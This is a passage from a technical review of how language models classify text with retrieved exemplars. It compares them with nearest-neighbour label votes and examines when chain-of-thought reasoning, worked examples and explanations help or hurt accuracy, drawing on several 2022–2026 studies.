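so that memes near the top of both lists came first. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B had a macro-F1 of 0.643 with no exemplars, 0.648 with five random ones and 0.708 with the five highest-scoring ones. Here almost the entire gain came from choosing the exemplars well, the reverse of the GermEval result. Retrieval by text or image alone reached about 0.69.

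The model did worse with one exemplar than with none, however the exemplar was chosen. Fine-tuning the same model gave 0.768. Even with five retrieved exemplars, the model missed more than half of the hateful memes.

Kmainasi and colleagues also tested whether asking for a rationale helps, but on other models and without examples in the prompt. The rationales changed macro-F1 on the hateful-or-not question as follows.

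| Model | No rationale | Rationale in English | Rationale in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5 | 0.628 | 0.642 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.493 |

With 1,000 test memes, differences this small could be due to chance. When Gemini 2.5 Pro missed hateful memes, its Arabic rationales typically described the image and read the dialect correctly but treated an implicit attack as humour. As with the Novell story, the reasoning was plausible but placed the boundary between categories differently from the annotators.

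### When retrieval pays

The number of labels explains some of the contrast between bank messages and defamation posts. If 77 labels are equally common, ten random exemplars include the right one with probability

1 − (76/77)¹⁰ ≈ 0.12

A prompt with randomly chosen examples therefore includes the right label about one time in eight, while a prompt with retrieved examples includes it much more often. With two labels and balanced examples, the prompt always includes the right label, so retrieval can only provide better examples of it.

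For retrieval to help, similar texts must also tend to have the same label, as messages about a missing card probably do. Two posts that use the same insult may have different labels if one names a politician and the other complains about nobody in particular. On GoEmotions, replacing similar comments with less similar ones made little difference, and copying the nearest neighbour's label gave a macro-F1 of only about 11%.

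Even when neighbours share a label, the model can use that agreement only if the prompt preserves it. Khrapunova allowed up to five of the ten exemplars to have the same label, so strong agreement among the neighbours remained visible. The GermEval prompts hid such agreement because they included equal numbers of examples from each class. Gnadt and colleagues did not test retrieval without this fixed class mix, so retrieval might have helped more than their results suggest.

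Finally, a written rule can replace exemplars if it is short enough. Six questions cover most of what annotators of the German posts were told to consider, and a few well-chosen fixed examples can illustrate them. Nobody has written an equally compact rule for separating 77 kinds of bank message, so retrieved exemplars can add more there.

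## Does the model add anything to a vote among the retrieved labels?

If retrieval helps because similar texts tend to share a label, a simple program could classify a text by counting its neighbours' labels, without a language model. In the GermEval experiments, only one of the four models consistently beat a program that copied the label of the nearest post. The CARP experiments, whose retriever had already learned the task, did not include this kind of baseline. To measure what the model contributes, an experimenter has to give the same neighbours to the model and to a voting program. *Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison, but on tables instead of texts.

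### Two ways to use the same eight neighbours

Wang and colleagues used 19 public datasets. Each row describes a case, such as a phone customer, and has a label, such as whether the customer later left. For every test row, a program found the eight nearest rows in the training data. The distance between two rows x and z is

d(x, z) = √(Σ (xⱼ − zⱼ)² + m)

The sum runs over the numerical columns, with each value expressed in standard deviations from the column's average, and m is the number of categorical columns in which the rows differ. A mismatch in one categorical column therefore counts as much as a gap of one standard deviation in a numerical column. Two customers who differ by 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations in two numerical columns and match in everything else are √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 apart.

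In the vote, each neighbour counts for 1/d, where d is its distance, so closer neighbours have more influence. The label with the highest total wins. Label consensus here means the share of the eight neighbours that have the most common label, regardless of distance.

Suppose four of a customer's eight neighbours left the company and four stayed:

| Neighbours' label | Distances | Votes (1 ÷ distance) | Total |
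|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.25 | 2.00, 1.25, 1.00, 0.80 | 5.05 |
| Stayed | 1.0, 1.25, 1.6, 2.0 | 1.00, 0.80, 0.63, 0.50 | 2.93 |

The consensus is 4/8, the lowest possible with two labels, so a plain count would tie. The weighted vote predicts that the customer will leave, because the neighbours who left are closer to the customer.

The language models received the same eight rows with their labels, nearest first, but without the distances. They also received the column names and a description of the task, which the vote cannot use. A model may have learned, for instance, that customers often complain before they leave.

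The four frozen models were Google's Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion. The prompt forbade any reasoning, Qwen3's thinking mode was off, and a program picked the label with the highest probability as the model's first token. The results therefore concern retrieval without chain-of-thought prompting.

### Average accuracy

With the full retrieval pool, the vote averaged 85.50% and the best model, Gemma3-27B, averaged 85.26%. The vote's lead over the other three models was statistically significant.

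| Model | Difference from the vote (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | −0.24 | −1.12 to 0.53 |
| Gemma3-12B | −1.93 | −3.31 to −0.79 |
| Qwen3-32B | −1.95 | −3.30 to −0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | −3.53 | −5.42 to −1.84 |

Pool size mattered far more than the choice between Gemma3-27B and the vote. With only 16 rows to retrieve from, the vote averaged 72.81% and Gemma3-27B 72.73%. The better neighbours from a larger pool raised each average by more than 12 points.

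The vote's narrow lead over Gemma3-27B depends on a single dataset of 768 diabetes records, where the model scored 5.98 points lower than the vote. Without that dataset, the model's average would be 0.08 points higher than the vote's.

Measuring performance by accuracy may also favour the vote. Several of the datasets have a rare outcome, and four of these, three on software defects and one on purchases by visitors to an online shop, account for 46 to 60% of the three weaker models' average deficit. Always predicting the common outcome would be right for roughly 84 to 90% of the rows in these four, and a vote tends to predict it too because most neighbours have that label. Macro-F1, which gives rare classes equal weight, might have produced a different ranking, but Wang and colleagues report only accuracy.

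They did test several other choices, using Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-8B. The vote had the highest average in 19 of the 21 combinations of neighbour count (4, 8 or 16) and pool size (seven sizes). Writing the rows as sentences and adding rules that the model had distilled from the training data raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 3.53 points with a pool of 64 rows, but the vote was still more accurate. They did not try placing the nearest row last, which had helped in most of the text experiments.

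Wang and colleagues also tested balanced labels, picking eight rows from the nearest 32 so that the classes were as even as possible. Accuracy fell on all 19 datasets, by an average of 7.49 points for Gemma3-12B and 10.58 for Qwen3-8B. The balanced rows were also farther away, so balance may not explain the whole loss. Still, the result makes it more likely that retrieval helped less than it could have in GermEval because the prompts always had equal numbers of exemplars from each class.

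### When the neighbours disagree

The model and the vote are nearly equal in accuracy, but they sometimes give different answers. Averaged over the datasets, Gemma3-27B corrected a wrong vote on about 3.2% of rows and overturned a correct one on about 3.4%. A method that could tell these cases apart in advance would reach about 88.7% accuracy.

Agreement among the retrieved labels helps a little in predicting whether a model will beat the vote. When four of the eight neighbours agreed, three of the four models beat the vote, Gemma3-27B by 3.60 points, while Qwen3-8B did worse than the vote. When five to seven agreed, all four models overturned more correct votes than wrong ones. Qwen3-8B did worst, trailing the vote by 9.91 points when five agreed. When all eight agreed, the models rarely departed from the vote and scored almost the same as it did.

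Combining the model with the vote may improve accuracy only slightly. If a tenth of the rows had a consensus of 4/8, using Gemma3-27B's labels for those rows and the vote for the rest would add 0.36 points to overall accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also divided the rows of each dataset into fifths by their average distance to their neighbours. Where consensus was 4/8 or lower, three models beat the vote in the closest fifth, Gemma3-27B by 8.1 points, and all four beat it in the middle fifth. The vote beat all four in the most distant fifth, by 1.6 to 9.8 points. The models' gains did not grow steadily as neighbours got closer, and some of these groups may be small, so the exact pattern is uncertain. Where consensus was 5/8 to 7/8, the vote was ahead in 58 of 60 combinations of model, consensus and distance.

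The result for distant neighbours is a little surprising, because one might expect background knowledge to help most when the exemplars are poor. Perhaps the models had learned too little about what the measurements in these tables imply. A language model's background knowledge should be more useful for classifying texts.

### The same comparison on texts

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, ran a similar test on six text datasets. For each new text, a general-purpose encoder retrieved the most similar training texts. Three language models received these as exemplars, and two simple classifiers used the same texts. One classifier took an unweighted vote among their labels, and the other was a logistic regression that learned from only those exemplars how strongly each word indicates each label. The accuracies below are for ten exemplars.

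| Dataset | Vote | Logistic regression | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (four topics) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| News Category (ten topics) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| AuTexTification (human or machine author) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Implicit Prompts (offensive or not) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
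| Tweets (four sentiment labels) | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The paper attributes the tweets to a 2019 competition on offensive language, but the labels are positive, negative, neutral and irrelevant, so the attribution is probably a mistake.

On AG News, the vote did about as well as any of the models. On SST-2, it was about 20 points behind them, presumably because the encoder found reviews that were similar in subject but not in sentiment. The models could judge the sentiment themselves.

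To see whether equal accuracy meant equal answers, Narnoli and Surdeanu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the share of texts that two classifiers label the same way and e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa between the vote and GPT-4o-mini was 0.87 on AG News but 0.09 on AuTexTification, where their accuracies differed by just one point.

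Three of the datasets have only two labels, so whenever the vote and the model disagree, exactly one is right. For these datasets, how often GPT-4o-mini corrected a wrong vote and how often it overrode a correct one can be calculated from the published accuracies and agreement rates.

| Dataset | Wrong votes corrected (% of all texts) | Correct votes overturned (% of all texts) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | about 24 | about 4 |
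| Implicit Prompts | about 4 | about 4 |
| AuTexTification | about 21 | about 22 |

The model added a great deal to the vote on SST-2. On AuTexTification, its answer differed from the vote on more than 40% of texts, with no overall benefit.

Narnoli and Surdeanu argue that models behave like a neighbour vote when the exemplars are relevant, and rely on what they learned in training when the exemplars are irrelevant. One annotator judged the exemplars for 50 texts per dataset and found about 79% relevant on AG News and 21% on the tweets. Across the six datasets, the correlation between relevance and GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the vote was 0.73 with ten exemplars. This is suggestive but not significant at the 5% level, which would require a correlation above about 0.81 with so few datasets. Implicit Prompts is an exception, with 76% of exemplars relevant but fairly low agreement. Narnoli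 and Surdeanu acknowledge that they have not shown that relevance causes the higher agreement.

Narnoli and Surdeanu also gave the models ten deliberately poor exemplars and compared the labels with those from zero-shot prompting. If the models ignored poor exemplars, the labels should match. GPT-4o-mini's labels nearly matched on News Category, with a kappa of 0.98, but kappa was 0.13 on the tweets. Poor exemplars often did change the answers. Only eight of the 18 kappa values reach 0.60, although Narnoli and Surdeanu describe the vast majority as substantial to near-perfect agreement.

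Research on the internals of smaller models offers a possible explanation for both kinds of behaviour. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters classify sentences when the labels are arbitrary. The models store each exemplar's class at the position of its label, match the new sentence's class against the stored ones, and copy the matching label, which resembles a neighbour lookup. When the labels are meaningful words, the preference for a label also depends partly on the word's meaning, and that part comes from elsewhere in the network.

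Narnoli and Surdeanu recommend replacing the language model with a vote when relevant exemplars are available. That is reasonable for AG News but less convincing for News Category, where GPT-4o-mini beat the vote by five points even though most exemplars were relevant.

### A baseline for retrieval with reasoning

Given these results, methods that combine retrieval and reasoning need to be compared with a vote among the retrieved neighbours' labels. The vote should use the same neighbours as the prompt, and studies should report how many wrong votes the model corrects and how many correct votes it overturns, as well as the difference in accuracy. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) includes this comparison in a study of text annotation and also analyses the mix of labels among the neighbours.

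Voting among the retrieved labels is cheap and can be hard to beat. On eight text classification tasks in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, the best nearest-neighbour classifier averaged 90.8% and the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 85.2%. Running the full benchmark of 37 tasks cost $0.14 with that classifier's embedding model and $154 with Gemini. But the classifier could search all the labelled training data, while Gemini was given no examples, so the comparison does not show how well Gemini would have done with the same neighbours in its prompt.

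The consensus results also suggest that researchers should test written reasoning first on texts whose neighbours disagree, because unanimous neighbours usually leave the model little to correct. This inference still needs testing, since Wang and colleagues studied tables and their models wrote no reasoning. A model that reasons might help at other levels of consensus or fail to help at 4/8.

A unanimous vote can also be wrong. For 26% of the SST-2 sentences, all ten retrieved exemplars had the same label, and GPT-4o-mini disagreed with that label about one time in eight. Since the model was far more accurate than the vote overall, many of those disagreements were probably corrections.

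The closest thing to a test with reasoning comes from biochemistry. In *Knowledge before Reasoning*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five reasoning-trained models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, classify enzymes by the reactions they speed up. The models could look up similar enzymes and their classes. In the best setup, they averaged 72.8%, compared with 72.3% for a vote among the most similar enzymes.

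The overall scores were again nearly tied, but they differed widely within some groups of enzymes. On 148 enzymes whose neighbours often had outdated labels, the models scored 49.9% and the vote 37.2%. On 209 enzymes with several correct classes, the models scored 84.8% and the vote 93.8%, even though any one of the correct classes counted as right. Li and colleagues found that when the neighbours pointed to different classes, the models tended to commit to one branch of the classification too early. Sometimes several labels are right, so disagreement alone may be a poor guide to where reasoning helps. The gains may not be due to reasoning, because the models also chose which evidence to look up, and Li and colleagues did not test them with reasoning turned off.

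A direct test on texts would run the same model on the same neighbours, with and without written reasoning, and compare both with the vote at each level of consensus. It would need a large test set. If only 100 texts had split neighbours and exactly one of two methods was right on 20 of them, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. With 1,000 such texts and the same proportion of disagreements, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, still more than a third of the largest average gain Wang and colleagues found at 4/8.

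## Experiments in which reasoning or worked examples did not help

In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the same exemplars with and without written reasoning on tasks other than text classification, and found that the reasoning mostly lowered accuracy. Cheng and colleagues kept the reasoning and varied the exemplars, and found that retrieved worked solutions seldom helped strong models. How much either result matters for classification depends on what caused it.

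### Learning a rule from exemplars

Zheng and colleagues used nine datasets, totaling 8,594 items, in which an exact rule connects every input to its output. The exemplars follow the rule, but the prompt does not include it, and the model has to produce the output for a new input. In one List Function item, the rule is to keep the numbers after the first zero in a list. MiniSCAN uses made-up words, some with direct translations and others that act as commands, such as "repeat the previous word three times".

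Sixteen models answered each item both directly and after reasoning, with the same exemplars, which had no rationales. Direct answering scored about 30% on average and chain-of-thought prompting about 25%, a gap of 5.10 points, or 20.42% of the chain-of-thought score. The datasets in the table are sorted by the average length of the answers with reasoning.

| Dataset | Material | Direct answering (%) | With reasoning (%) | Loss (points) | Tokens per answer with reasoning |
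|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | Text | 62.79 | 60.04 | 2.75 | 135 |
| SALT | Text | 37.72 | 34.15 | 3.57 | 176 |
| MiniSCAN | Text | 20.88 | 17.18 | 3.70 | 240 |
| COGS | Text | 19.73 | 14.88 | 4.85 | 244 |
| List Function | Numbers | 44.58 | 38.80 | 5.78 | 305 |
| 1D-ARC | Symbols | 41.30 | 34.93 | 6.37 | 360 |
| MiniARC | Symbols | 17.11 | 10.36 | 6.75 | 420 |
| RAVEN | Numbers and symbols | 17.25 | 7.37 | 9.88 | 435 |
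| ARC | Symbols | 10.01 | 7.50 | 2.51 | 914 |

Reasoning did better in only 16 of the 142 combinations of model and dataset, and ten of those 16 were on text. The relative gap was also smaller on text. Zheng and colleagues report it as 10.42%, but the averages in the table give a gap of nearly 12%.

On COGS and List Function, the gap widened as the number of exemplars increased from 3 to 15. That is discouraging for retrieval, which often puts 10 or 20 exemplars in the prompt. More elaborate reasoning made results worse. Direct answering beat ReAct, which alternates thoughts with actions, by 8.02 points, and a "tree of thought" prompt, which has the model imagine three experts in discussion, by 9.64.

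### Distance between the exemplars and the answer

When a model answers directly, its answer comes right after the input–output pairs in the prompt. Reasoning puts other text in between. To test whether the length of that text matters regardless of its content, Zheng and colleagues had six models write filler before answering. The models recited one to eight Shakespeare sonnets, or counted down to one from a number between 50 and 400. The filler put about 150 to 1,200 tokens between the exemplars and the answer, compared with 150 to 500 for typical reasoning.

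Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer. The exception was counting down on COGS, where the models often refused to start from 200 or 400.

In a second test, the researchers removed the conclusion from reasoning a model had already written and placed the rest before the exemplars. The model then answered directly. Accuracy recovered substantially but stayed lower than when the model answered directly without any reasoning.

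The table is also consistent with this explanation. On the datasets other than ARC, the loss grows with every increase in answer length. On ARC, direct answering scored only 10%, so accuracy had little room to fall. But the datasets differ in other ways, and harder tasks may both need longer reasoning and be easier to get wrong.

Neither test fully isolates the effect of distance. Reciting a sonnet is a second task that could interfere with the first. Moving the reasoning to the front may have helped because bad reasoning has less influence there, regardless of distance. The row of dots in Wei and colleagues' arithmetic test did little or no damage, so filler isn't always harmful.

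Something in the reasoning itself was leading the models to wrong answers. On MiniARC and COGS, filler hurt performance less than real reasoning did, even when the filler was longer, so distance also can't explain the whole loss.

### Finding the rule and applying it

Zheng and colleagues next split the task in two. In one prompt they asked the models for the rule behind the exemplars, and in another they gave them the correct rule to apply. On both List Function and MiniSCAN, the models were worse at finding the rule than at applying it.

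On List Function, the share of items on which a model succeeded at both finding a rule and applying it was close to its accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting, as one would expect if the models reasoned in those two steps. On MiniSCAN, the models succeeded at both steps on only 5.32% of items, but their chain-of-thought accuracy was 16.65%. At least two-thirds of their correct chain-of-thought answers were therefore on items where they had failed at least one step.

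A List Function item shows how this can happen. Llama 3.1 405B had to transform the list 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93, and the correct answer was 53, 40, 93, the three numbers after the zero. Its reasoning described a different rule, based on whether each number was greater than the next. The program it wrote for that rule would have returned 89, 21, 53, 40, but the model still gave the correct final answer.

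To explain such cases, Zheng and colleagues propose that a chain-of-thought answer draws on two processes. In explicit reasoning, the model states a rule in the trace and applies it, while in implicit reasoning it continues the pattern in the examples without stating a rule, as it does when answering directly. On this account, chain-of-thought prompting does worse because the explicit rule is often wrong and because the trace separates the examples from the answer, which weakens the implicit process that might have produced the right answer.

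They tried to measure the two contributions on items that the models got right with chain-of-thought prompting. Cases where the stated rule was wrong but direct answering was right were 7.5 times as common as the reverse on List Function, and 3.6 times as common on MiniSCAN. This evidence is weaker than it seems because direct answering was a separate run, which does not show what happened inside the chain-of-thought run. The ratios also partly restate the fact that, on these items, the models answered correctly without reasoning more often than they found the right rule.

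People, too, can find some patterns easier to recognize than to put into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* started from tasks on which people do worse when they think in words, and identified three types on which chain-of-thought reasoning also makes models do worse. On one task, o1-preview scored 36.3 points below GPT-4o.

Zheng and colleagues also tested three reasoning-trained models on MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN. The best, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 26.81%. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company, averaged 26.46% when it answered directly, using about a thirteenth as many tokens, but only 12.81% with chain-of-thought prompting. Training a model to reason thus seems to avoid most of the drop caused by chain-of-thought prompting, but it gave no clear advantage over direct answering.

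The averages combine tasks with very different results. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.5 points higher than DeepSeek-V3's direct answers on RAVEN but 6.8 points lower on COGS, the only text task of the three. The other two reasoning-trained models, QwQ-32B and o1-mini, averaged 13.51% and 18.68%, below all four ordinary models in the comparison. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be better at finding the rules.

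### Worked solutions in mathematics

Cheng and colleagues varied only the exemplars and had the models reason in every experiment. They tested the models on the 1,319 arithmetic problems in GSM8K and the 5,000 competition problems in MATH.

A scoring error had inflated earlier gains from exemplars and had to be corrected first. The prompt instructed the model to put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command, but the usual scoring script for GSM8K took the last number in the response. In one case the correct answer, 6, was in the box, but the script recorded 12, which came later in the response. Exemplars taught the models to end with the answer, so the script recorded it.

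After Cheng and colleagues corrected the script to read the number in the box, zero-shot prompting scored higher than every few-shot setting. But they corrected only the zero-shot scores in this first comparison, which made it unfair to few-shot prompting instead. They used the corrected script for all prompts in the later tests of retrieval.

Still using the old script, they also replaced parts of the exemplars with "xxx", first the questions, then the solutions as well, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each step until it returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level. Since the closing phrase helped even on its own, much of the benefit of exemplars must have come from showing where the answer goes.

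With the scoring corrected, the researchers chose eight exemplars in seven ways, including by similarity and at random. None of these methods reliably beat zero-shot prompting for recent models, and changing the number of exemplars did not help much. The occasional gains on GSM8K were about 0.2 points, or roughly three questions.

A comparison of individual errors gives an idea of how precise these results are. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 183 questions wrong without exemplars and 182 wrong with eight. Only 91 of the errors were the same. The exemplars turned 92 wrong answers into right ones and 91 right answers into wrong ones. With that many changes, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about

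√(92 + 91) / 1,319 ≈ 0.010

or one percentage point. The experiment could easily have missed a real gain or loss of one or two points, which is as large as many of the effects reported for classification.

Exemplars clearly helped some weaker models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B). The newer Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without exemplars even though it is smaller than two of these models, so size was not the deciding factor. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models have already learned the kind of reasoning shown in exemplars from worked solutions in their training data.

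The exemplars might also have been too simple for strong models, so the team replaced their solutions with ones written by Qwen2.5-Max or DeepSeek-R1. These generally worked better than the standard solutions but rarely raised scores above zero-shot. One exception was Qwen2.5-72B, which scored higher on MATH with six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max than it did zero-shot.

Finally, Cheng and colleagues corrupted the exemplars' solutions but left the questions intact. They replaced half the tokens with "XXX", shuffled all the words or replaced every word. In most settings this did little harm to Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest model sometimes did as well or slightly better with half the tokens replaced than with intact solutions. They conclude that strong models make little use of the exemplars' content and rely on the instructions.

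Adding exemplars changed whether Llama 3.1 8B was right on 14% of the GSM8K questions, so it may be too strong to say that the model ignores them. But almost any change to a prompt can alter the steps of a long calculation, so this result doesn't show that the model learned anything from the exemplars' solutions.

### Which tasks benefit from reasoning

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering, with 1,218 comparisons in total. Chain-of-thought prompting raised performance by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought prompting and 56.1 without it.

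That last group includes text classification, which covers topics, sentiment, hate speech and misinformation. The paper plots the results for each category but gives no average for classification alone. The pooled gain of 0.7 points is only a rough guide to the gain on classification, because it also includes tasks as different as translation and answering questions about a passage.

Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests on 14 models, without exemplars.

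| Type of task | Direct answering (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2 | 56.1 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Soft reasoning (everyday language, several inferences) | 58.3 | 60.3 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 |

Much of the gain on knowledge questions also came from mathematics. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, up to 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response. Adding a fixed set of worked examples mostly did not change which datasets benefited from reasoning.

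None of their datasets is an ordinary text classification task, but a few have fixed labels. In FOLIO, the model reads several statements and decides whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. Average accuracy across the 14 models was 58.1% with direct answering and 64.7% with reasoning. Reasoning can therefore help on tasks with fixed labels if the decision takes several logical steps.

Sprague and colleagues investigated why reasoning helps by having models write a formal plan for each problem, such as a short program. On many datasets, answering directly from the plan brought only a small part of the gain. Most of the gain came from working through the plan step by step, and running the plan with a separate program usually did better still. Reasoning seems to help mainly by letting models keep track of intermediate results, which classifying a short message rarely produces.

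Guo and colleagues have more direct evidence on classification. Larger models made modest gains, but the results for four small models were much more erratic. The table shows how many points of macro-F1 each small model gained or lost from reasoning without exemplars. TREC sorts questions by the type of answer they ask for, such as a person, a place or a number.

| Model | AG News | TREC | SST-2 | Irony | Sarcasm |
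|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +3.98 | −1.33 | +0.47 | −0.75 | +0.33 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.65 | −5.94 | +0.10 | +19.68 | +18.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.65 | −11.35 | −0.39 | −8.22 | −9.93 |
| Qwen3 8B | +5.64 | −5.86 | −2.32 | +22.05 | +21.02 |

Reasoning improved all four models' results on news topics and worsened them on question types. Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning is more useful for subjective tasks such as detecting irony and sarcasm. But the two models that gained a lot on those tasks were less than 50% accurate when answering directly, though each task has only two labels. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the best direct answers on both tasks, lost 8 to 10 points with reasoning. In small models, reasoning may have done more to correct a tendency to overuse one label than to help them understand irony.

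### How much applies to explained exemplars

None of these experiments tested the full combination of retrieval and reasoning for text classification. Zheng and colleagues used exemplars without rationales, Cheng and colleagues tested only mathematics, and Sprague and colleagues used the same worked exemplars for every question.

Park and colleagues' test on customer requests is the classification experiment closest to that of Zheng and colleagues. Both used exemplars without rationales, but in Park's test reasoning lowered scores by only half a point on average, compared with 3.7 points on the four text datasets in the first table. The harm may be smaller in classification because the label names already contain much of the information the model needs.

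The distance effect could still operate, but probably only weakly when the reasoning is short, because a trace as short as the rationales in CARP would take up less space than even the shortest filler. But rationales also lengthen the exemplars. Twenty rationales of 50 words each add 1,000 words to the prompt and push the earliest exemplars much farther from the answer.

On the other hand, including rationales in the exemplars gives them the same layout as the new answer. In the pattern tasks, each exemplar went straight from input to output, and reasoning appeared only for the new item. Matching the layouts could offset some of the harm from distance, but the pattern experiments didn't test this.

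Results on AG News hint that exemplars and reasoning can interfere with each other. Reasoning helped all four small models when they had no exemplars, but it lowered accuracy for all three of Khrapunova's models, which had retrieved exemplars with rationales. This evidence is weak because the models and prompts differed, and CARP's results with GPT-3 suggest the opposite.

Difficulty in finding the rule matters more when an organisation has invented its own labels. For example, a model may have to infer from the exemplars where a bank draws the line between two kinds of message. If it states the wrong rule, it may reject the correct label even when copying the nearest exemplar's label would have been right. GPT-4o may have made this kind of mistake on the Novell story.

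Rationales could help here by supplying the rule, which leaves the model only the easier step of applying it. But this works only if the rationale states the convention the annotators used. A language model that writes a rationale from a text and its label has to infer that convention, so the rationale may contain the same kind of error. Rationales based on the annotators' guidelines should be less prone to this. The six legal questions in the GermEval experiments, which came from the annotation scheme, raised the scores.

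The formatting benefit that Cheng and colleagues found almost certainly applies to classification. Exemplars show which answers are allowed, which should prevent some invalid answers, such as GPT-3's "Neutral" in the CARP experiments. Studies should report invalid answers separately from wrong labels, because readers may otherwise think exemplars improved the model's judgement when they only improved its formatting.

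Their finding that the content of exemplars hardly matters is less likely to apply, because shuffling the exemplars' labels lowered accuracy in tests by Milios and colleagues. The value of the rationales is more doubtful, because removing them from CARP's exemplars lowered accuracy by only about a point or less. Corrupting the rationales while keeping the correct labels would show whether a newer model needs their content or only their format.

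## Are the explanations true, and do they fit the label? The 2022 tests on GPT-3

A model that sees explained exemplars will usually explain its own answer too, but most of the experiments so far scored only the answer. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, also checked whether each explanation was true to the text and whether it supported the answer.

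The 2022 tests on GPT-3 used one classification task and two question-answering tasks. The classification task came from e-SNLI, a dataset for natural-language inference, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, false or neither. One question-answering task used artificial stories about who does what to whom, and the other, Adversarial HotpotQA, used short paragraphs mixed with decoys. Each test set had 250 items.

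The four models were Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT and three from OpenAI: the original GPT-3, InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) and text-davinci-002. Ye and Durrett chose the exemplars at random (32 for e-SNLI), so the main results are for exemplars with explanations but without retrieval.

### Explaining before or after the label

In one e-SNLI item, the first sentence describes a person in black who is bowling, and the second states that the person is a girl. The correct label is "neither". In explain-then-predict prompting, a form of chain-of-thought prompting, the exemplar's answer reads "Because not every person is a girl, this answer is Neither." In predict-then-explain prompting, it reads "Neither, because not every person is a girl."

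A model that names the label first can't use its own explanation to choose it, though the exemplars' rationales can still influence the label.

The table shows accuracy on e-SNLI in percent. The number after each ± is the standard deviation across sets of exemplars, with five sets for InstructGPT and three for the others.

| Model | No explanations | Explanation first | Label first |
|---|---|---|---|
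| OPT | 44.0 ± 3.8 | 39.3 ± 7.8 | 43.4 ± 1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 43.3 ± 5.7 | 40.4 ± 4.5 | 48.7 ± 2.4 |
| InstructGPT | 56.8 ± 2.0 | 41.8 ± 2.5 | 59.4 ± 1.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1 ± 2.0 | 75.6 ± 7.6 | 69.4 ± 5.0 |

Having InstructGPT explain before answering lowered its accuracy by 15 points, far more than the choice of exemplars could account for. The same prompt raised text-davinci-002's accuracy by 6.5 points, but this gain is much less certain. The results varied widely across only three sets of exemplars, so the difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points if the results are independent.

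On the question-answering tasks, explaining before answering raised InstructGPT's accuracy from 54.8 to 58.5% on the artificial stories and from 53.2 to 58.2% on HotpotQA. (The paper's running text gives the second gain as 56.8 to 59.4, but those are the e-SNLI figures for naming the label first.) On the stories, it also raised text-davinci-002's accuracy by 14.9 points but lowered OPT's by 10.9. Ye and Durrett were reluctant to draw scientific conclusions from text-davinci-002 because OpenAI had not published how it differed from InstructGPT.

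### Factuality and consistency

Ye and Durrett call an explanation factual if it is true to the input, and consistent if the answer follows from it. In one of the artificial stories, Richard punches Daniel, a typist, and James punches Jonathan, a tailor. When asked who punches a typist, the model answered "James", explaining that Jonathan is a typist and James punches Jonathan. This explanation is consistent because the answer follows from it, but it is not factual because Jonathan is a tailor.

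InstructGPT showed the opposite failure on a HotpotQA question about whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. It correctly gave their birth years as 1835 and 1808, but answered "George Atzerodt", the younger man.

The artificial stories follow a rigid format, so a program could check every explanation. The results below are percentages from one set of exemplars.

| Model | Order | Answer correct | Explanation factual | Explanation consistent |
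|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Explanation first | 30.0 | 77.2 | 47.2 |
| OPT | Answer first | 39.6 | 64.0 | 81.2 |
| GPT-3 | Explanation first | 46.8 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| GPT-3 | Answer first | 52.4 | 52.4 | 83.2 |
| InstructGPT | Explanation first | 58.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 |
| InstructGPT | Answer first | 54.8 | 51.6 | 95.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | Explanation first | 86.0 | 91.6 | 85.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | Answer first | 81.6 | 83.2 | 96.4 |

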